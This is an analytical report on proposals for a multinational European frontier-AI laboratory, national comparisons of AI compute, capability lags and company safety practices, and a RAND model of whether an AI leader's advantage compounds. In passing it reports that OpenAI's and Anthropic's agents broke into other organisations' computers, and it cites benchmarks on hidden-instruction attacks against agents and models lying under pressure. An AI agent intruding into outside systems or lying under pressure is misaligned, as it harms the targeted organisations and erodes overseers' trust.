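Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) set out the earlier plan in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative whose 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They argue that existing and planned computers would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. These computers include Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, France's planned Alice Recoque and the five gigafactories, which they expected by 2027. The EU had committed over €20 billion to such facilities.

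The Oxford memo projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is about 14 times the cost of that cluster. Much of the gap arises because the Oxford figures cover one run and one cluster, while Leicht's budget covers a laboratory that keeps up for years. The memo acknowledges that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Its projections also extrapolate from past trends. They put a 2026 training run at $1.1 billion, while a footnote mentions that Amodei expected runs of $5–10 billion by then. Leicht's total is probably closer to the cost of staying at the frontier.

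The two plans also define "frontier" differently. Abecassis and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is at or near the state of the art in key capabilities, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that a laboratory can get close for less money. Leicht wants a model as good as the best American one and would regard getting near it as failure. Part of the difference in price between the plans is therefore the cost of closing the last few months of the gap.

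The memo proposes a few core sites, with other computers spread among the members. Countries could contribute money, computing time, data or people, and would receive access in proportion to their contributions. Appointed leaders would run the project with some oversight from governments. The memo doesn't name members, set a total budget or say how members would vote. Leicht proposes members and a budget but doesn't specify voting rules either. Neither plan gives a launch date.

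*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the memo on the OECD's AI website that does not represent the OECD's official views, explains why sharing makes economic sense. It compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Each country's bill then has two parts:

*country's cost = (its share × cost of development) + (cost per use × its own use)*

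Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million for the $6.6 billion training run and could then run the finished model on their own computers. They could split Leicht's larger budget the same way, because the cost of experiments and researchers doesn't depend on how many people use the result.

Adding up planned computers overstates what a project could do with them. Chips in different countries exchange data more slowly than chips in one building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an experiment in which a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread across sites. The experiment is old and methods may have improved, but a project that took twice as long to train each model would not stay at the frontier. The public supercomputers also already have users, and Leicht says openly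 that he would take the machines away from other researchers.

The memo's evidence on talent is weaker still. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left home decades ago, and many of the citations are for old work. Leicht wants engineers who recently worked at a leading laboratory, because they know its unpublished methods. He calls hiring them a mostly legal form of industrial espionage, and expects it to become harder as laboratories restrict what each employee can see.

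On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg announced a much smaller project, a nonprofit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative, with resources worth over €1 billion. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the countries are considering giving it 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. Leicht's project would have over 260 times as many chips. The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, and should begin operating between April and June 2027. ECFR had recommended bets of this kind in February, arguing that the present approach to AI may run into limits. Leicht considers them worthwhile long shots, but thinks that if a better method exists, a laboratory with far more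 compute will probably find it first.

### CERN, Airbus and the F-35

Supporters of pooling resources often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members worked together because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, much as frontier training has. CERN also built its machines one at a time, so its members could judge each before paying for a larger one. Leicht instead wants most of the money committed on the first day, because he expects the US government to tempt members away.

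The comparison with CERN is poor in other respects. As Belfield points out, CERN's research has little military use, so it could include countries that were rivals. A frontier model's parameters would be worth stealing, and the project's members could not publish their methods as physicists do. The project would also compete with companies that release better models every few months, while CERN had no such competitors. ITER, the international fusion project that the memo also lists, shows how slow such collaborations can be. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to start in 2034.

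Airbus is a better precedent because it had to sell a product against a strong American rival. France and Germany founded it in 1970, and Britain and Spain joined later. Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes how governments supported it with finance, research and promises to buy aircraft, and kept political support by giving each country part of the work. Airbus was able to compete even though it depended on American suppliers, including General Electric, which made the engines for its first A300s.

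But Airbus had more time than an AI project would have. It did not deliver more airliners than Boeing in a year until 2003. An airliner can stay in production for decades, so its maker, like POSCO with its furnaces, has much longer to recover the cost than the developer of a frontier model. Airbus's history therefore supports the claim that governments can share the ownership and work of a large company, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do so fast enough.

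Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, and allies' level of access depends partly on what they pay. He puts its initial cost at $400 billion and acknowledges that it became notorious for delays and overruns. The programme shows that allies will share the cost of a strategic technology on this scale. But they accepted American control over the programme, and Leicht's project is meant to end that dependence.

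### Companies, one nation or an alliance

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, asks which kind of Western project should build advanced AI, up to and including AGI. He compares private companies, a single national project and a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies. His paper, which he wrote in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

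| Property | Private companies | National project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this proposal, a safe project is one that releases no system until it has tested the system thoroughly and shown that it will not cause a catastrophe. Companies do worst by this standard because competitors and shareholders push them to release early. A national project has fewer commercial pressures, but its government may hurry to gain an advantage over other countries. The allied project would include nearly every important supplier of advanced chips, so it should have a long lead and could use some of it for testing.

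Belfield ranks a national project first on security because it can vet its staff and guard its buildings strictly. Each additional country gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British contribution. Belfield would reduce this risk by putting the allied computers in the United States, under American security agencies.

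He argues that a joint project would make war less likely because rivals fear a surprise attack, and a leader would find it hard to plan one secretly with several governments and companies involved. Members would also have to tell each other when a large training run was starting and how much compute it would use. They could share some of this information with China to reassure it. The argument is plausible, although China might be just as alarmed by an alliance that controlled the chip supply and intended to keep it out.

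The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. The top ranking for safety also depends heavily on the project having a lead, and a project without the United States would start far behind. It would still benefit from several governments watching each other, but it would be under pressure to catch up. Belfield considers such a project second-best, useful mainly as a threat that could persuade Washington to include its allies. Persuading Washington looks harder since the June order, which treated citizens of allied countries as a security risk.

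### Objections and replies

**American retaliation.** Washington could respond with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence, which would hurt Europe badly while Ukraine depends on that intelligence. Leicht admits that AI policy has no clever answer to this, and that members would simply need to be more powerful. Washington could also offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht would counter this by making contributions impossible to withdraw. He also hopes that Americans would not take the project seriously until its chips were running. But a project that looked hopeless to Washington could hardly persuade treasuries to risk $500 billion and researchers to leave the world's best laboratories.

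Nearly all the project's chips would come from Nvidia, and the US government could block the sale. Some American officials favour selling chips to China because they fear it will otherwise make its own, but that reason doesn't apply to Europe, which would go without. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold ASML's machines and, if Japan and South Korea joined, memory chips and other equipment. Nvidia needs these supplies and wants many customers, so it might lobby for the project. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, points out that ASML's monopoly has given Europe almost no influence in past disputes over export controls, because the United States can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. The likely founders would also have no memory-chip makers among them. Abecassis and colleagues address the problem in a footnote, where they assume that access to American chips will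 continue.

The project would also need American coding agents until it built its own. Leicht budgets $3 billion for them and hopes that an American laboratory would sell access because it expected the project to fail. Chinese open-weight agents could be a fallback, but he thinks they would make reaching the frontier even harder.

Joint decisions could be slow. Belfield considers unanimity, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, and worries that any of them could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. In his design, the American government therefore decides after consulting the others, who can leave if they disagree. A project without the United States has no obvious member to make the final decision. Leicht would address this by keeping governments out of technical decisions and having the czars carry messages in both directions. That would help with speed, but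 someone would still have to decide whether to release a model that half the members consider dangerous.

**Public opposition.** Voters may object to paying for a technology that threatens their jobs. Leicht budgets $80 billion to win their support, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes" and compares with the hundreds of billions that governments spent on the pandemic and the energy crisis. He also expects people to dislike the project less than American companies, since it would not need to sell addictive products. However, people gave up little to receive pandemic aid, while this project would ask them to accept data centres and a more powerful version of the technology they fear. Leicht gives no calculation for the $80 billion, although it is the second-largest item in his budget.

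A third contender could worsen the race by pushing the others to go faster, though whether it would increase the total risk depends on how they respond. If the project hired engineers for their former employers' secrets, it would also shorten the leader's lead, leaving the leader less time for caution. Leicht argues that if a follower published its weights and stayed four months behind, every dangerous capability would reach terrorists four months after American laboratories developed it. A project that kept its weights secret would avoid this as long as nobody stole them. The Oxford memo expresses hope for a race to the top, in which laboratories compete for researchers by being responsible.

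Brookings (2026) says no coalition of middle powers can match American investment, since five companies were expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026. Leicht's proposed project would spend less than a fifth as much per year. He replies that those companies need most of their computers to serve customers, and the project would have no customers at first. This is a good answer for the first few years, but afterwards the American companies would have revenue to pay for the next model, while the project would have to ask its members for more money.

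The best alternative is guywj's suggestion that the same countries first form a coalition to bargain for access, pooling ASML's machines, Korean memory, Canadian energy and other assets. Like Leicht's project, the coalition could fail if Washington drew members away one by one, but trying it would cost far less. If the coalition held together but bargaining failed, its members could use it to start the joint project. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, so there was at least something to bargain over. Bargaining first would delay the project, however, and Leicht estimates that a year's delay would add $200 billion to its cost.

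### Safety or independence

Leicht's design would mainly give members independence. Nobody outside the member countries could switch the model off, and members could use it to defend their own hospitals and power grids. His budget has no item for safety research or testing, though some of the staff would presumably do it. One percent of the budget would be $5 billion, roughly 40 times the initial funding of Britain's AI Security Institute. The czars are supposed to tell the project about their governments' requirements, but he doesn't give anyone explicit power to stop a training run.

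The Oxford memo goes further by making responsible development a goal. It argues that a publicly owned project need not seek quick profits and could invest in making models reliable, but it specifies no tests, danger thresholds or conditions for stopping. Belfield's allied project is the only one of the three with a real safety procedure, but the project depends on US participation. The procedure includes risk assessments and evaluations before, during and after each frontier training run.

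Public ownership would remove the pressure from shareholders, but the project would still be under pressure to catch up quickly, because every delay makes catching up more expensive and members may leave if they see no results. If finishing the tests on a frontier model meant showing it in month 29 instead of month 23, the director would have strong reasons to show it before the tests were finished.

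Forethought suggests that middle powers instead use their leverage to insist that American superintelligence, when it arrives, refuse to help the United States disempower them. This would cost much less than building a rival, but middle powers would need some way to check that the AI would really refuse.

If governments do build the project, they could make its funding conditional on safety. Leicht wants contributions to be irrevocable, but the money could still be paid out gradually. Members could put their full contributions into a common fund at the start, and the fund would release money for each new batch of chips only after the project's latest model had passed agreed tests.

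## The countries compared on resources, capability and safety

The United States has far more money and chips than China, the EU and South Korea, and its models are some months ahead in capability. The countries differ much less clearly on safety. The companies with the best safety grades are American, but xAI, also American, ranks below two Chinese companies. The capability scores in the table come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The safety scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

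| | United States | China | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion (2025) | $12.4 billion (2025) | Over $2 billion (start-ups, first half of 2024) | – |
| State money | No national model programme | $138 billion venture fund, partly for AI | About €7 billion of new money in InvestAI | $3.5 billion planned from 2027 |
| Share of frontier AI compute (2025–26) | About 75% | About 15% | Under 5% | Part of the remaining 5% |
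| Capability score of best model tested (April 2026) | 1260 | 800 | – | – |
| Months behind the leaders | 0 | 7 on average since 2023 | 6–12 (late 2025) | Over 8 (August 2026) |
| Graded companies with a published risk framework | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | None graded |
| Safety scores, out of 4.3 | 0.65–2.66 | 0.47–0.88 | 0.33 | None graded |

The European lag is an estimate for Mistral. South Korea's lag is a minimum, because Motif 3 still scored below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. This assumes the two editions of the Artificial Analysis index are comparable.

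### Money and chips

Private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the dollar amounts. Stanford HAI warns that this figure probably understates China's total investment because it excludes government guidance funds, which invest public money in AI companies. The figure also excludes Alibaba's spending on its own models, but it excludes the much larger spending of American cloud companies too.

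Even if China spent its whole $138 billion state venture fund on AI in a single year, its total AI investment would be about $150 billion, a little over half of American private investment. The true figure must be far lower, because the fund also has to pay for robotics and other technologies.

Estimates of compute depend on what researchers count. The shares in the table come from the bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which relies on the research group Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified computers. However, Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) puts China's share even lower than the table does. It used customs records to trace where AI compute had gone since 2022, and found 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that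 China made itself.

Customs records can miss chips smuggled into China despite American export restrictions. Epoch AI separately estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's compute, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

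Chinese companies also have less income to spend on their next models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How to calculate a lag

To say that one country is eight months behind another, researchers need a scale of capability and the date when the leader was where the follower is now. CAISI borrows its scale from school testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Each AI model has a capability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

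*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))*

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the results to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5, and CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

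Laboratories release models only every few months, so a model from the trailing country usually scores between two of the leading country's models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the lag. Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 in December, and the best American models scored 142 in February and 148 in June. Counting from the weaker American model gives a lag of ten months, and counting from the stronger one gives six. A straight line between the American scores reaches 145 in April, which gives eight. The blogger prefers fitting a line, which makes the result depend less on when each company released its models.

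The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. On the tests that DeepSeek reported itself, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. It scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. But on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44 percent to Claude's 60, and on a private set of abstract puzzles it scored 46 percent to Claude's 63.

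CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips, so it has an interest in finding that America leads. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check its results. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to make sure it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result that doesn't favor American companies.

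Epoch AI finds a similar lag using a different index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Yet Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale's zero is. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model is 37 percent behind GPT-5.5, but it would be 4 percent behind if CAISI added 10,000 points to every score. The lag in months would not change, so it is the better measure.

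The comparison still covers only released models. A laboratory that holds a model back for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, will seem to lose part of its lead even if it has the same model and knowledge as before. If more American laboratories slow their releases, observers may wrongly conclude that China is catching up.

### Open-weight models and countries

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. This figure doesn't measure the lag between countries, because each group includes models from several countries. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some weaker models, Mistral publishes those of its best, and Alibaba keeps its strongest Qwen model closed. A country's lag has to be measured from its best model, open or closed. If the best open-weight model is Chinese, China can't be further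 behind than that model, but it could be closer if a Chinese company has a better closed one.

The four-month figure is also less certain than it looks. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months. Both estimates can be right if progress comes in jumps. If an American laboratory gained 8 points with a single release four months ago, a model at the level of the previous frontier would be 8 points and four months behind.

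### How far followers depend on the leader

China's laboratories have stayed within 14 months of the frontier with between a seventh and a fifth of America's compute. Good engineering explains part of this, but the laboratories probably also needed distillation and published research.

A laboratory can distil only a model that already exists. If American companies released nothing new for a year, a Chinese laboratory that relied on distillation would approach the last American model and then run out of better answers to copy, while one that relied on its own research would continue past it. The measured lag would shrink in both cases for the first few months, so a shrinking lag alone wouldn't show which method a laboratory relied on.

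DeepSeek's results are weak evidence that V4 Pro was trained on a stronger model's answers. V4 Pro did well on familiar kinds of question and worse on private tests, as a model trained that way might. But the same pattern would appear if DeepSeek had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks or published only its most flattering results. It is hard to say more without seeing the training data.

A follower also depends on the leader's published research, but the leader cannot take that back. If American laboratories blocked all distillation, Chinese engineers would still have the papers they had already read. A follower that lost access to new models therefore wouldn't have to start again, though it would probably fall behind faster than its past lag suggests. American laboratories benefit from published research too, because they can use the methods for saving compute that DeepSeek and Moonshot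 publish.

South Korea and the EU are the most interesting pair for studying how institutions affect capability. The EU's economy is about ten times as large as South Korea's, yet the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China was Korean. Stanford HAI also counts five notable Korean models in 2025, behind 50 American and 30 Chinese ones. South Korea's government gave chips to competing teams, which is a plausible reason for this, although one strong model is not much evidence.

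### What companies publish about risk

The Future of Life Institute's experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and planning for extreme risks. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, came next with 0.88 and 0.87, ahead of xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33.

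All five American companies had published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, and none of the other four had. National law does not fully explain this difference, since Mistral had no framework despite signing the EU's code of practice, and Meta had one despite refusing to sign. Mistral may have been slower to prepare because the Commission could not yet fine anyone in June.

A safety framework may also do little to bind the company that wrote it. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. xAI has thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure for deciding about release when one is crossed. Most of the frameworks lack numerical thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a company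 had broken its own rules.

The grades partly measure openness. Four of the five American companies answered the Institute's questionnaire, compared with one of the three Chinese companies (Z.ai), and Mistral did not answer. A Chinese company may give its regulator information that it never publishes. The Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese law. It says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Since the reviewers had already given credit for Chinese law, we can't use those ratings to test whether the law makes companies safer.

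The Institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. Companies earn credit in its index for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 call, which the Institute organised, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company that disagrees with the Institute about superintelligence will score slightly lower.

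### How the models behave in tests

Benchmark results avoid some of these problems because researchers can give every model the same questions. The index includes results from Stanford and from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit:

| Model | Country or bloc | Resisting harmful requests (higher is safer) | Refusing prohibited requests (higher is safer) | Attacks on agents (lower is safer) | Lying under pressure (lower is safer) |
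|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 0.94 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.87 | – | 68.0 | 53.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | United States | 0.91 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 0.68 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 32.6 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | China | 0.80 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | China | 0.99 | 0.86 | – | 38.5 |
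| Mistral Large | European Union | 0.47 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 58.6 |

The first test, HarmBench, measures whether a model can be talked into helping with something harmful, with other language models grading its answers. The second, AIR-Bench, uses 5,694 prompts that break government regulations or company policies, in 314 categories of risk. The published average for Gemini on this test is lower than all four of its component scores, so it must contain an error. The third test measures how AI agents respond to attacks, such as instructions hidden in the material they read. The last checks whether a model will contradict its beliefs under pressure.

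Chinese and American models do not differ consistently in how well they refuse harmful requests. Alibaba's model matches GPT-5.5 on HarmBench, and Z.ai's has the best score on AIR-Bench. The refusal test that China requires for registration may have helped these two models, but DeepSeek works under the same rules and did much worse on both benchmarks. The results for lying are just as mixed. Z.ai's model did better than Claude, and DeepSeek's did better than Gemini and Grok.

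American models have a clearer advantage when someone attacks an agent, but this is mainly true of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Grok did about as badly as DeepSeek. On hazardous questions about viruses, where a lower score is again safer, Claude scored 42 and Grok 44, while Gemini scored 99.5, as high as the Chinese models.

In its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI found security shortcomings and censorship and warned of risks to American national security. The independent tests support the finding that DeepSeek's models are easy to attack, but they don't support extending it to all Chinese models or assuming that all American ones are better. In a test like the one on agents, DeepSeek would differ hugely from GPT-5.5 but hardly at all from Grok. CAISI's 2026 evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the earlier problems.

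Good behaviour on a benchmark also doesn't mean that a company can contain its models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the two models that best resisted attacks, but both companies' agents later broke into other organisations' computers.

### Whether institutions explain the differences

Nine companies, five of them from one country, are too few to separate the effect of national institutions from that of other factors. American companies average 1.78 in the safety index and Chinese companies average 0.74, a difference of about 1. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, which are subject to the same federal law, is twice as large. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and no change in American institutions can explain both moves.

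Differences in capability also make it hard to tell how much a country's institutions affect its companies' safety practices. Companies at the frontier are the first to build models that might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so they have more reason to test for these dangers. They also have more money to do it. DeepSeek received an F for risk assessment, but it might test more under the same Chinese law if it had Anthropic's revenue and most capable model. We would need to compare companies in different countries with similar capability, and there are hardly any such pairs.

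The way a company releases its models also affects safety. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, and none has added protections that survive retraining, so anyone with the skill can train the refusals out. American companies keep the weights of their best models and can add filters, watch for abuse and ban accounts. It is doubtful that national institutions cause this difference. Alibaba operates under the same government as DeepSeek but keeps its best model closed. A company that is behind also has a commercial reason to give its models away, which is to attract users who would otherwise choose the leader.

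Laws that changed at a known date provide better evidence. China's 2025 national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content, and the index credits all three Chinese companies with watermarking text, but only Google DeepMind among the American ones. This is the clearest effect of a national rule in the comparison, although the Institute relied on the standard and reports of enforcement, and did not test whether the companies' output carries the labels. American companies also published fuller frameworks as deadlines in state and EU law approached. The law probably encouraged that, but the companies were weakening their pledges to pause over much the same period.

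America has more money and compute, and its models are several months ahead of China's in capability. Both leads remain after every reasonable correction to the figures. American companies also disclose more about how they assess risk, though xAI does so only barely. The tests do not support a general ranking of countries by the safety of their models. Knowing who developed a model and how its weights are released is more useful for judging its safety than knowing which country it comes from.

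## A simulation of whether a country that falls behind can catch up

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, but we can't infer from that gap whether a follower could still catch up after AGI arrived. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to study this. The leader's advantage kept growing in about 80 percent of his simulations, but his choice of parameters guaranteed that result in most of them.

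Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead in AI that strengthens itself. The lead raises a country's income, and the extra income widens the lead, until no policy the follower can afford will restore the balance soon enough to be useful. The term adapts Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to take over the world. A decisive economic advantage doesn't require military force, and a country with one might never use it to dominate anyone.

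### Four gaps between leader and follower

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and energy that run AI. The capital gap covers other productive assets, such as factories.

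The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, a gap of 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is then a weighted sum:

*income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)*

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so deploying more AI is like adding workers. He values each unit of AI labour at between one and 16 human workers. For the upper figure, he assumes that an AI system works 168 hours a week instead of 40, about four times as many, and is four times as efficient.

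Each simulation begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader gains from outside advantages like better research institutes or more favourable regulation. These advantages then fade, and the gaps drive one another:

*yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap*

*yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap*

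*yearly change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap*

Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). A richer country can build more data centres (μ). The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader's technology. Only λx can be positive, which would mean that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

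In the model, hardware limits the leader when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. Another term, τ, then holds deployment back, and the technology gap responds only to the deployment that the hardware can support. Hardware scarcity therefore depends on the difference between the two countries, so the limit would not apply if both were equally short of chips and used AI equally widely.

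### When a lead feeds on itself

When hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, the lead grows if

*βρ > λxλz*

In words, the loop between using AI and improving it must be stronger than the combined forces that erode the two gaps. When hardware is scarce, the leader has to build data centres before it can deploy more AI, so the loop runs through its income, and the condition becomes

*βμ > λx(λh + μ)*

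The left side is the gain from turning income into hardware and hardware into better AI. The right side combines the erosion of the technology gap with the erosion of the hardware gap, after subtracting the hardware that the leader's existing hardware lead helps pay for.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several cases. In the "stable gap" case, the effects are moderate. In the "development flywheel" case, gaps erode faster, but deployment and technology reinforce each other very strongly.

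| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | How much technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | How much income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| λx | What the technology gap does by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| λz | What the deployment gap does by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
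| λh | What the hardware gap does by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.2 |

With plentiful hardware, the gap does not settle at a stable level, because βρ (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225). If the technology gap stayed at 1, it would add 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which shrinks by 15 percent a year, so the deployment gap would settle at about 2.7. A deployment gap of that size adds 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.15. The technology gap therefore grows, which widens the deployment gap further.

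Scarce hardware reverses the result. Now βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is less than λx(λh + μ), at −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015. A technology gap of 1 supports a hardware gap of only 0.5, which adds 0.1 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes 0.15, so the lead shrinks. The leader would probably run into this limit even if it started with plenty of hardware, because its deployment lead would soon outgrow its hardware lead.

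The system is stable, but the lead shrinks so slowly that policymakers in the following country would hardly notice. With these values, the gaps eventually close by about 2 percent a year, so half of the remaining gap would still be there after 32 years.

The development flywheel diverges whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.81 against 0.04 for λxλz. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.09 against 0.02. A chip shortage slows this leader but doesn't stop it, because its higher income lets it build hardware faster than the follower. This "hardware moat", as Sytsma calls it, is his most original result. It could give a country a lasting advantage even if rivals copied its technology and AI never sped up its own development.

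This gives some support to Ding's view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, applies the idea to DeepSeek's R1 model, which seemed to match leading American models for much less money. DeepSeek's efficiency helped close the capability gap, but it did not give Chinese firms more data centres or put AI into more of their products.

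### How often the follower caught up

Nobody knows the true values of the parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times and ran the model for 20 simulated years each time. He divided the runs equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, under a hundredfold income gap | At least a hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
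| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Starting from equality, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

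Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had self-accelerating progress (a positive λx). Only 82 runs reached that gap without it, and 80 of those involved the hardware moat. The deployment loop alone produced only two, because a leader that deploys AI so quickly soon needs more hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-accelerating progress and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-accelerating progress took only three years.

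Sytsma counts every growing lead as a decisive economic advantage. But in the middle group of runs, where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. A country with about three-quarters of its rival's income still has plenty of options. Sytsma's own verbal definition requires that the follower be unable to restore the balance, and by that definition many of these leads had not become decisive within the 20 years.

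### Fast and slow investment

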